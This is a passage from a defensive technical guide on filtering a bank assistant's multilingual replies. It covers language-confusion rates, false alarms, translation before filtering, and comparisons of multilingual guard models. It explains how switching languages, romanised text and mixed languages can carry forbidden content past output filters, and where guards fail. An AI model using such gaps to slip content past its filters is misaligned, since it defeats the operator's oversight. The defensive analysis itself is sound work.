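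Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report more recent figures in *Language Confusion Gate*. They had models translate English sentences into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Arabic and Korean. They kept only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output was an error. Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% by GPT-5-Chat, 1.21% by Grok 4 and 5.07% by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters were rarer, ranging from none of Claude's translations to 2.27% of Qwen's.

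These models date from 2025, and newer ones may switch languages by mistake less often. The percentages can't be compared with line-level pass rates, because a single stray letter counts as a failure. Zhang, Huang and colleagues avoided the older benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its language identifier sometimes labels correct text as wrong. A bank's own check will raise false alarms for the same two reasons.

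Measures with similar names can differ. Marchisio and colleagues' "word-level pass rate" is the share of replies with no words in the wrong language, excluding replies that have a whole line in the wrong language. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce language confusion, defines "word pass rate" as the share of words in the right language. A 200-word reply with one stray word fails by the first definition and scores 99.5% by the second.

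A bank also can't rely on a slip rate measured on another model. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on six small open models, giving each one worked examples in various languages. The examples' language affected confusion much less consistently across models than it affected classification tasks.

One accidental wrong word can lead to a long passage in another language, and a language check can't distinguish that passage from a deliberate switch. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) found the point where Llama 3 8B first slipped into the wrong language. They replaced the word or word-piece there with the one a multilingual version of the model would have written, then let the reply continue. This raised the line-level pass rate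 from 36.5% to 68.9%.

Slips can also come from a fault in the servers that run a model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a configuration error in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters. If the bank's filter suddenly flags more replies, staff should ask the model's provider about faults before assuming an attack.

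### Is language confusion a security problem?

*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) links language confusion to a different kind of attack, embedding inversion, in which an attacker who has obtained a text's embedding uses a model to reconstruct the text. The attacker's model often wrote in the wrong language, and the more confused it was, the worse it reconstructed the text, with an overall correlation of −0.62. Chen and colleagues did not test whether confusion helps content get past an output filter.

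They also suggested watching for high confusion as a warning of an attack, using a measure they call language confusion entropy. If p is the share of text in each language, then

confusion = −Σ (1 − p) log p over expected languages − Σ p log p over unexpected languages

With natural logarithms, a text that is 80% English and 20% Polish scores 0.37 when only English is expected. If the same 20% is spread evenly over four languages, the score rises to 0.64, so the measure responds most to scattered mixtures. A reply entirely in Polish adds nothing to the second sum, because log 1 is 0. The first sum has no finite value for that reply, because p is 0 for English. Counting replies by language would be a simpler warning sign for the bank, which mainly worries about a complete switch into one language.

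### Refusals in the wrong language

Refusal training can also change the language a model answers in. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to stop refusing. They trained these models to refuse again, using pairs of answers to teach them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. They then sent the models 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

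The table shows the results for the 8B model. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an average over the 12 languages.

| Language of the training examples | Replies in the request's language, average | Slovak | French | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 91 | 74 | 98 | 59 |
| English only | 69 | 23 | 95 | 3 |
| Six widely used languages | 82 | 56 | 97 | 3 |
| All 12, in equal numbers | 68 | 63 | 22 | 4 |
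| All except English | 71 | 67 | 77 | 2 |

Every kind of training made the model much safer but also made it answer less often in the user's language. Training in a language didn't reliably keep the model's replies in that language. French was one of the 12 languages in the balanced set, yet only 22% of replies to French requests were in French after training. The 70B model still answered in the user's language close to 100% of the time in almost every case, so the problem may mainly affect smaller models. A bank that retrains a small model should measure its reply languages again.

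Some models tend to refuse in English even when the request is in another language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered nearly all of these requests with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 2% of its replies to Spanish requests were in Spanish, and across the 11 languages other than English, an average of about 10% of replies matched the language of the request. A same-language check would flag most of these refusals, even though the bank would want the model to refuse. A permitted-language list that includes English would let them through.

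### Why most flags are false alarms

Take an invented example in which an assistant sends 100,000 replies a day. In 50 of them, someone has made the model switch languages to get forbidden content past the filter. Another 1,000 have an innocent language mismatch. The check flags 98% of real mismatches and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other replies.

| Replies | Number a day | Share flagged | Flags |
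|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile switches | 50 | 98% | 49 |
| Innocent mismatches | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| All other replies | 98,950 | 0.5% | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,524 |

Only 49 of the 1,524 flagged replies, or 3.2%, are hostile. If the application blocked them all, it would withhold 1,475 harmless replies a day, about 30 for each hostile one.

A better language identifier would hardly help, because the innocent mismatches really are in another language. Even a perfect one would raise 1,050 flags, of which 4.8% would be hostile. The hostile share depends much more on the number of hostile switches. It would be 0.3% with 5 a day and 40% with 1,000. Few companies know how many their own application gets.

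A flag is therefore weak evidence about the customer, and the bank shouldn't lock an account or accuse anyone because of one. The bank may still have a good reason to hold a Polish reply, even if every Polish-speaking customer is honest, because its filter misses too much in Polish.

### Five responses to a flag

| Response | What the customer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | a fixed refusal | loses many harmless replies |
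| Ask the model to answer again in the expected language | a new answer, after a longer wait | the customer may not be able to read it |
| Translate the reply and filter the translation | the original reply if it passes, after a wait | translation errors can hide a disclosure or create a false one |
| Send the reply to a stronger filter | the original reply if it passes, after a wait | the stronger filter may also be weak in that language |
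| Log only | the original reply at once | stops nothing |

Logging is enough for a trial period and for switches between two permitted languages.

Checking flagged replies with a stronger second filter can greatly reduce the number of harmless replies lost. Suppose the 49 flagged hostile replies all contain forbidden content, and the second filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It would stop 39 hostile replies and 74 harmless ones, instead of 49 and 1,475. The other 10 hostile replies would reach users, which might be acceptable for fee rules but not for passwords.

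Running a slower filter on 1.5% of replies is practical, but some strong guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. NVIDIA's guardrail software allows 1,024 tokens for this by default. If the model reaches that limit before giving a verdict, the software usually treats the text as unsafe. Developers should raise the limit before they use such a model, or the second filter may block harmless replies.

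Translating the reply also lets the customer keep an answer in their own language. The delay is worthwhile only if the translation preserves forbidden content well enough for the English filter to recognise it.

Asking again moves the content into a language the filter handles well. If the model discloses a fee rule in Polish and then repeats it in English, the bank's guard is much more likely to catch it. The guard missed 6% of forbidden English replies in the earlier test. At that rate, about 3 of the 49 hostile replies would get through even if the model repeated the disclosure every time.

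The model may not follow the second instruction. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues added to the prompt a warning against mixing languages, the share of one small Qwen model's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Asking for a whole answer in English should work better, since models that switch languages often switch to English, but the bank would have to test this. The application should retry only once and send a fixed message if that fails, so that the customer doesn't wait through repeated failures.

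Asking again is risky if the first reply was a refusal, because the model may comply the second time. Krasnodębska and colleagues also warn that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe. An application with a same-language check should therefore not ask again after a refusal. Whichever check is used, the new reply has to pass through every filter, including the language check.

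For the bank's assistant, the best combination is probably to log switches between English and Spanish and to ask once for a new answer when a reply is in any other language. The new answer should be in Spanish if the customer wrote in Spanish, and otherwise in English. If the check holds back the new answer too, the application should send a fixed message with a way to reach staff. The bank could later use translation or a stronger filter for Polish, once staff have measured how many Polish disclosures of its fee rules the chosen method catches.

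### What the check misses

A language check can miss a few foreign words in a long reply, and a few words can be enough to cause a problem. The identifier will probably label "We can waive your overdraft fee una vez al año" ("once a year") as English. Even if it detects the Spanish, the sentence will pass the check because the bank permits Spanish. It then goes to a guard that staff may have tested only on single-language replies.

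Checking at several levels finds more of these passages. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures confusion over the whole response, line by line and token by token. For single tokens, it checks only the characters' script. This is fast and finds one Thai word in an English reply, but it can't distinguish Spanish from English, which share an alphabet. Marchisio and colleagues' word-level test has the same gap because, for languages in Latin letters, it looks only for characters from outside the script.

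A stricter rule for single words would catch more but also block more legitimate text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a tool that stops a model from choosing words in the wrong script as it writes. It cut stray Latin letters in one model's translations from 12.1% to 2.0%. But it would have allowed only 86.7% of the cases that human reviewers identified as natural uses of English, such as for a technical term.

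The language check does not catch forbidden content in a permitted language. If the guard misses 6% of English disclosures, it will still miss 6% after the bank adds the check. Someone whose Polish request fails can try again in Spanish.

### Speakers of languages left off the list

A short list of permitted languages excludes many that the model can write. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used 20 prompts to ask models which languages they support, then checked the answers with language-identification software. The check confirmed up to 134 languages for GPT-5.4 and 140 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the bank used GPT-5.4 and permitted only English and Spanish, it would block more than 130 languages that might otherwise work.

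The overall share of replies held can hide the effect on a small group of customers. Suppose 600 of the 100,000 daily replies are in Polish, to customers who wrote in Polish. Holding all of them would affect only 0.6% of the day's replies, but those customers would have every reply held. The bank should therefore count held replies by the language of the request. It could also use these counts to decide which language to test and add next.

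Attackers and customers who also know English can switch to it immediately, so the burden falls mainly on people who read only an excluded language.

Customers can at least understand what happened if the refusal is in their own language. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which can refuse in the language of the user's message, has built-in refusals in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Anyone else gets English, so the customers most likely to need help may get a refusal they can't read. Developers can write their own messages, and in its example NVIDIA tells them to add other languages as needed. But NVIDIA also says that any language outside the nine falls back to English, so the bank would have to test whether a Polish message actually appears.

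The standard English message, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", wouldn't help much in Polish either, because it gives no hint that the same question might work in English. The bank could write its own message, checked by a Polish speaker, that lists the languages the assistant can answer in and explains how to reach someone who speaks Polish. The bank could also show this information before the customer types anything.

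The bank could also prepare fixed Polish answers to common questions, such as opening hours or how to report a lost card. A person would review each one once, and because the model doesn't write them, they can't disclose a fee rule by accident. The application has to skip the language check for these answers, or the check will hold them.

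## Making the filter read more languages

Fixed Polish answers cover only the questions staff anticipated. If the bank wants its assistant to converse in Polish, its filter has to recognise a fee rule in Polish. The bank can translate each reply into English and filter the translation, or switch to a guard model trained on more languages. If it runs the assistant's model on its own servers, it can also look for signs of forbidden content in the model's internal activity.

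### Translating replies before filtering

The application identifies the language of each reply. It sends English replies directly to the filter and translates the others into English before filtering them. If the translation passes, the customer gets the original reply. The customer never sees the translation, so it can be clumsy as long as it preserves any forbidden content.

This suits the bank's guard model, because staff have already tested its fee-rule category in English. It helps the eight-word match less, because a match depends on how the translation happens to be worded. Translation software might turn the Spanish disclosure into "We waive an overdraft fee every 12 months for customers with 3 years of account history." That shares a run of only seven words with the bank's rule, so the filter would miss it. If the software had written "one overdraft fee" instead of "an overdraft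 fee", the filter would have caught it.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested how well translation works for detecting toxic comments, using human-written, human-labelled texts in 17 languages. Translating into English and using an English classifier gave a higher AUROC than the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. When the original-language classifier had been trained on comments from the same source as the test, translation did better in only 3 of 7.

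The first result probably overstates the advantage of translation, because the researchers compared the best score from each approach in each language, and translation had more combinations of software to choose from. When they used the same classifier on the originals and the translations, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation software, so the bank would gain least where its filter is probably weakest. Even so, poor translation can be better than none. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, judged toxicity more accurately in six of seven low-resource languages when the text was translated first.

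A language model may also refuse to translate a harmful text. If the application passed the refusal on to the filter, the filter would approve it, because "I can't translate that" contains no fee rule, and the customer would receive the original text. The application has to detect refusals and block the original text when one occurs. In the Meta study, further training on translation examples reduced Llama's refusals in every language. Dedicated translation software may avoid the problem. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), who built NVIDIA's multilingual guard *CultureGuard*, chose Google Translate for their training data partly because it didn't refuse harmful texts.

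*PolyGuard* (2025) split long training texts into chunks, translated each one separately and joined the results. A bank that translates long replies this way should also join the chunks before filtering. Otherwise one chunk might contain "you can have this once a year" and another might mention the overdraft fee, but neither would contain the whole rule.

Translation also adds delay. A guard model can classify a reply with a single word of output, but translation software has to write out the whole reply. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a 300-token reply would take three seconds to translate. Only customers who get replies in languages other than English would have this delay.

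### How developers build a multilingual guard

A multilingual guard avoids the translation delay by classifying each reply in its original language. Developers usually build one by translating labelled English examples, keeping the labels and training a model on the translations.

SEALGuard, for Southeast Asian languages, is a simple case. Shan and colleagues put 29,604 English requests through Google Translate to get versions in nine other languages. They trained on only 5% of them, or 1,480 requests in ten languages each, and kept most of the rest for testing. They started from SeaLLM, a chat model that already knew the languages, and adapted it with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the model's original weights (its learned numbers) unchanged and trains two small tables, A and B, whose product it adds to them:

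new weights = original weights + A × B

For a table of 3,584 by 3,584 weights, this means training about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The training raised the share of harmful requests that SeaLLM caught in the test from 15% to 97%. The model could evidently already read the languages but hadn't learned to identify harmful requests in them.

Translated English examples may miss harms that depend on local culture. Joshi and colleagues tried to correct this with a longer process:

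1. A language model picks out the English examples that refer to a particular culture.
2. A second model rewrites them for the target culture, changing details such as names, places and festivals. Four models then label each rewritten example, and the developers keep it only if the majority agrees with the original label.
3. Google Translate puts all the examples into eight languages.
4. The developers translate each example back into English and run an English guard on both English versions. They discard the example if the two verdicts differ.

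The last step doesn't need a model that can judge Thai or Hindi. But as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, it discards good translations when translating them back introduces errors. It also can't detect an error that leaves the verdict unchanged.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) translated examples from the CultureGuard data into ten Indian languages with Google Translate. Their guard checks both requests and replies.

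Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, used far less multilingual data, about 6,000 examples alongside 30,000 in English. Their guard explains its reasoning before giving a verdict on a request. They had GPT-4o-mini write the explanations for training, along with versions of the requests that used local slang and references. To rank these versions by difficulty, they translated them back into English and measured how far their meaning differed from the original. They trained the guard on the closest versions first and the most distant last.

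### Tests that resemble the training data

SEALGuard's 97% recall came with a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, calculated from the published scores. On the same test, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 59% of harmful requests in English and 50% in the other languages, while OpenAI's Moderation service caught 60% in English and 29% in the others. But SEALGuard was trained on requests from the same sources as the test, translated by the same software. In addition, all the harmless requests came from one collection of everyday instructions, while the harmful ones came from other collections. A guard could therefore score well partly by learning to tell the collections apart. Balani and Panda object to easy harmless examples for the same reason.

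The evidence for IndicGuard's small language gap has a similar weakness. On a 100-point scale, its F1 was 1.2 points lower in the Indian languages than in English for requests, and 1.0 point lower for replies. Google Translate produced the Indian-language text for both training and testing, so the guard judges Google's Hindi about as well as English but may do worse on Hindi written by people or by another model.

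Joshi and colleagues' results show how much a guard's score can rise when the test resembles its training data. They compared CultureGuard with PolyGuard and with an older NVIDIA guard built on the same underlying model but trained on English data. The table gives average F1 over nine languages, including English.

| Test | English-trained guard | CultureGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's requests | 63.9 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
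| CultureGuard's replies | 79.0 | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| PolyGuard's requests | 57.6 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| PolyGuard's replies | 68.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 |

CultureGuard and PolyGuard each did better than the other on its own developer's test. A buyer who saw only one of those tests would be misled about which guard was better, or at least about how much better it was.

Multilingual training also helped much less with replies than with requests. CultureGuard beat the English-trained guard by more than 21 points on requests in both tests, but by only 6.5 and 4.4 points on replies. A team choosing an output filter should therefore ignore improvements measured on requests.

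The cultural rewriting added little. Across eight tests, ordinary translation raised average F1 from 64.2 to 81.7, and adding rewriting raised it to 82.8. On PolyGuard's replies, the version with rewriting scored slightly lower than the one without. Rewriting would matter even less for the bank, whose fee rules don't depend on culture.

### Languages left out of training

Nobody has enough labelled examples to train a guard in every language, so developers hope that training in some languages will carry over to others. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) relied on this carry-over for 87 of the 100 languages its guard supports.

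To choose the other 13, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages and used XLM-R, a multilingual model, to turn the translations into embeddings. They averaged the embeddings for each language and clustered the averages into eight groups. Related languages and those with the same script tended to be in the same group. The researchers then picked one or two widely used languages from each group and trained XLM-R on English safety examples translated into those languages.

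The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages it hadn't been trained on, its average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese.

Bansal and Mishra also tested whether training a guard in a related language helps. On Indian languages, a guard trained in Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained in Chinese scored 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored higher by less than a point. A guard trained in Hindi and Chinese scored highest on both groups, but it probably also had twice as many training examples.

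Joshi and colleagues found that training a guard in a few varied languages may be enough. They trained versions of their guard in 2 to 12 languages and tested each in 17. On PolyGuard's replies, average F1 was 68.1 with two training languages, 73.3 with four and 73.2 with twelve.

These results may overstate how well training carries over, because the tests, including all of CREST's main ones outside English, contain a lot of machine-translated text. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with naturally collected examples, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8 and the smaller one scored 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this shows the limits of translated data. CultureGuard also did poorly on Abdullahi and colleagues' African-language test, where it barely beat a guard that flagged everything.

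IndicGuard's scores fell further in languages it hadn't been trained on, even with translated text. On replies, it averaged 88 across the ten Indian languages it had been trained on and scored between 78 and 84 in six others, with Konkani the lowest.

The evidence for MrGuard is better because it was tested on five collections from other researchers, which the paper describes as written or annotated by native speakers. On one of them, RTP-LX, its F1 was 91.0 in the five languages it was trained on and 86.9 in three others, French, Hindi and Swahili. Mixing several languages in harmful requests lowered its F1 only slightly, from 98.2 in English to 96.7, but lowered that of Aegis 2.0, a guard trained on English, from 86.7 to 45.6.

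CREST's main advantage may be speed. It has about half a billion parameters, and Bansal and Mishra say it runs more than ten times faster than large guards. *Opir* (2026) describes another family of small guards designed to reduce delay, some of which were trained on translations into 23 languages. MrGuard is likely to be slower than either because it writes an explanation with each verdict.

### False alarms that the scores hide

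Two of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, contain only harmful requests. No guard can raise a false alarm on such a test, so its F1 depends only on recall. With F1 on a scale from 0 to 1,

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

MrGuard's F1 of 0.974 on MultiJail means it caught about 95% of the requests. A guard that flagged everything would have scored a perfect 1.

The larger version of CREST scored 93.3 out of 100 on MultiJail but 69.8 on XSTest, the test with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. XSTest normally has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 62.

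Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, caught 58.57% of the harmful ones and classified 58.67% of all prompts correctly. With no errors on harmless prompts, the last two figures could be this close only if nearly every prompt was counted as harmful. They fit a test of 450 prompts with 449 counted as harmful and 1 as harmless, so the researchers probably misread the labels. The standard XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. If the researchers used that set, at least 63 of the 263 prompts IndicGuard flagged were harmless, a false-positive rate of at least 25% instead of the reported zero.

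*HaloGuard 1.0* reports the two kinds of error separately. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests the guard missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it flagged. The two versions have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Languages | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 / 22.1 | 0.3 / 16.1 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1.0 / 16.2 | 1.3 / 12.7 |
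| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4 / 22.5 | 1.9 / 17.6 |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 2.0 / 22.9 | 2.6 / 17.8 |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 5.8 / 68.5 | 9.3 / 60.7 |
| Southeast Asian languages | 8.7 / 62.7 | 12.0 / 52.6 |

The English row is a fairer comparison than the small version's 9.5% miss rate and 4.3% false-positive rate on separate English benchmarks. Compared with this row, the small version missed more harmful requests in Indian languages than in English, although the 9.5% figure would make it appear to have missed fewer.

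The larger version flagged fewer harmless requests, but still flagged more than half of those in the last two groups. The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages, but their own figures don't support that explanation. Harmful examples made up 29% of the training data in the Indian group and 30% in the Southeast Asian group, but only 25% in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group, where the guard did much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause misses than false alarms.

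The table doesn't include the seven African languages that were in the training data. The developers say its results come from a test on their own data, separate from PolyGuard's. But the average F1 matches the PolyGuard result to one decimal place for both versions, so it isn't clear that there were two tests.

HaloGuard, SEALGuard and MrGuard judge only requests, so the bank couldn't use any of them as an output filter without further training and testing.

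### Agreement between languages

Yang and colleagues also measured whether a guard gives the same verdict on a request and its translation:

cross-lingual consistency = pairs with the same verdict in both languages ÷ all pairs

XSafety contains the same requests in several languages. On this dataset, MrGuard gave the same verdict to a request in English and in another language more often than the other guards did, especially when the request was harmful.

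A high consistency score doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. Suppose a guard misses 40 of 100 forbidden replies in English and 40 of the same 100 in Polish. If it misses the same 40 in both languages, its consistency is 100%. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, its consistency is 20%. Its recall is 60% in each language in both cases.

The score is more useful for finding replies to examine. When the bank's guard catches an English disclosure and misses its Polish translation, a Polish speaker can check whether the translation or the guard caused the miss.

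### Reading the model's internal activity

OmniGuard (Joshi et al., 2025) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity instead of on the text. Texts with the same meaning can produce similar activity in different languages, so a classifier trained mostly in English may work in others. The classifier adds little delay because the model has already done most of the computation.

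Joshi and colleagues object that the method is specific to one model, which makes it hard to apply widely. The bank would need a new classifier whenever it changed models. It also couldn't build one for a model it rents through a service that returns only text.

Nor does internal activity always separate forbidden from harmless text, as Balani and Panda's poor result in Amharic showed.

### Which option suits the fee rules

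None of these guards comes with a category for overdraft fees, so the easiest option to try first is translation, which uses the category the bank already has.

If the delay is too long, the bank can train its own guard further on Polish versions of its forbidden replies and of similar but harmless ones. Judging by SEALGuard's training set, one or two thousand English examples might be enough, although fee rules may be harder to learn. Whichever option it chooses, the bank should test it on Polish replies written by its own assistant rather than machine translations.

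### Combining a language check with a filter

Someone who wants forbidden content can choose the language that works best, so the highest miss rate in any language matters more than the average:

worst-case miss rate = highest value, over all languages, of (share that the language check lets through × share that the filter misses)

Suppose an application's filter has a recall of 95% in English and 40% in a language it doesn't cover. The table compares three set-ups.

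| Protection | Missed in English | Missed in the other language | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Filter and language-consistency check | 5% | 2% × 60% = 1.2% | 5% |
| Filter with translation | 5% | 15% | 15% |

In the second row, the check stops 98% of replies in the uncovered language. English then becomes the easiest way past the filter, so improving the check further wouldn't lower the worst case. In the third row, the application has to serve the language, so it can't use the check to block it. Translation raises recall to 85%, but the filter still misses 15% of the replies it should catch.

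The 1.2% assumes that the two layers make independent errors, so that the filter misses the same 60% of replies whether or not they get past the check. But mixed and romanised text can confuse both language identifiers and guard models, so the replies that get past the check may be the ones the filter handles worst. If the filter missed all of them, 2% of the forbidden replies would get through instead of 1.2%.

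That is still below 5%, but it applies to the mix of replies in the test. Suppose 98 of 100 test replies use standard spelling and the check stops them all, and the other two are romanised and pass both layers. Someone who always asks for romanised text would then succeed every time the model complied. The bank therefore has to calculate the worst case for each form of text as well as for each language.

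The same assumption matters if the application runs the filter on both the original reply and its translation, and holds the reply if either is flagged. With independent errors, the combined miss rate would be 60% × 15%, or 9%. But a vague disclosure may be hard to recognise in any language. If the filter also missed the original of every reply it missed in translation, the combined rate would stay at 15%. The second check can also add false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 4% of harmless originals and 2% of their translations, the application would hold between 4% and 6% of harmless replies. The bank can measure both effects by running the two checks on the same labelled replies and counting how many forbidden ones pass both and how many harmless ones fail either.
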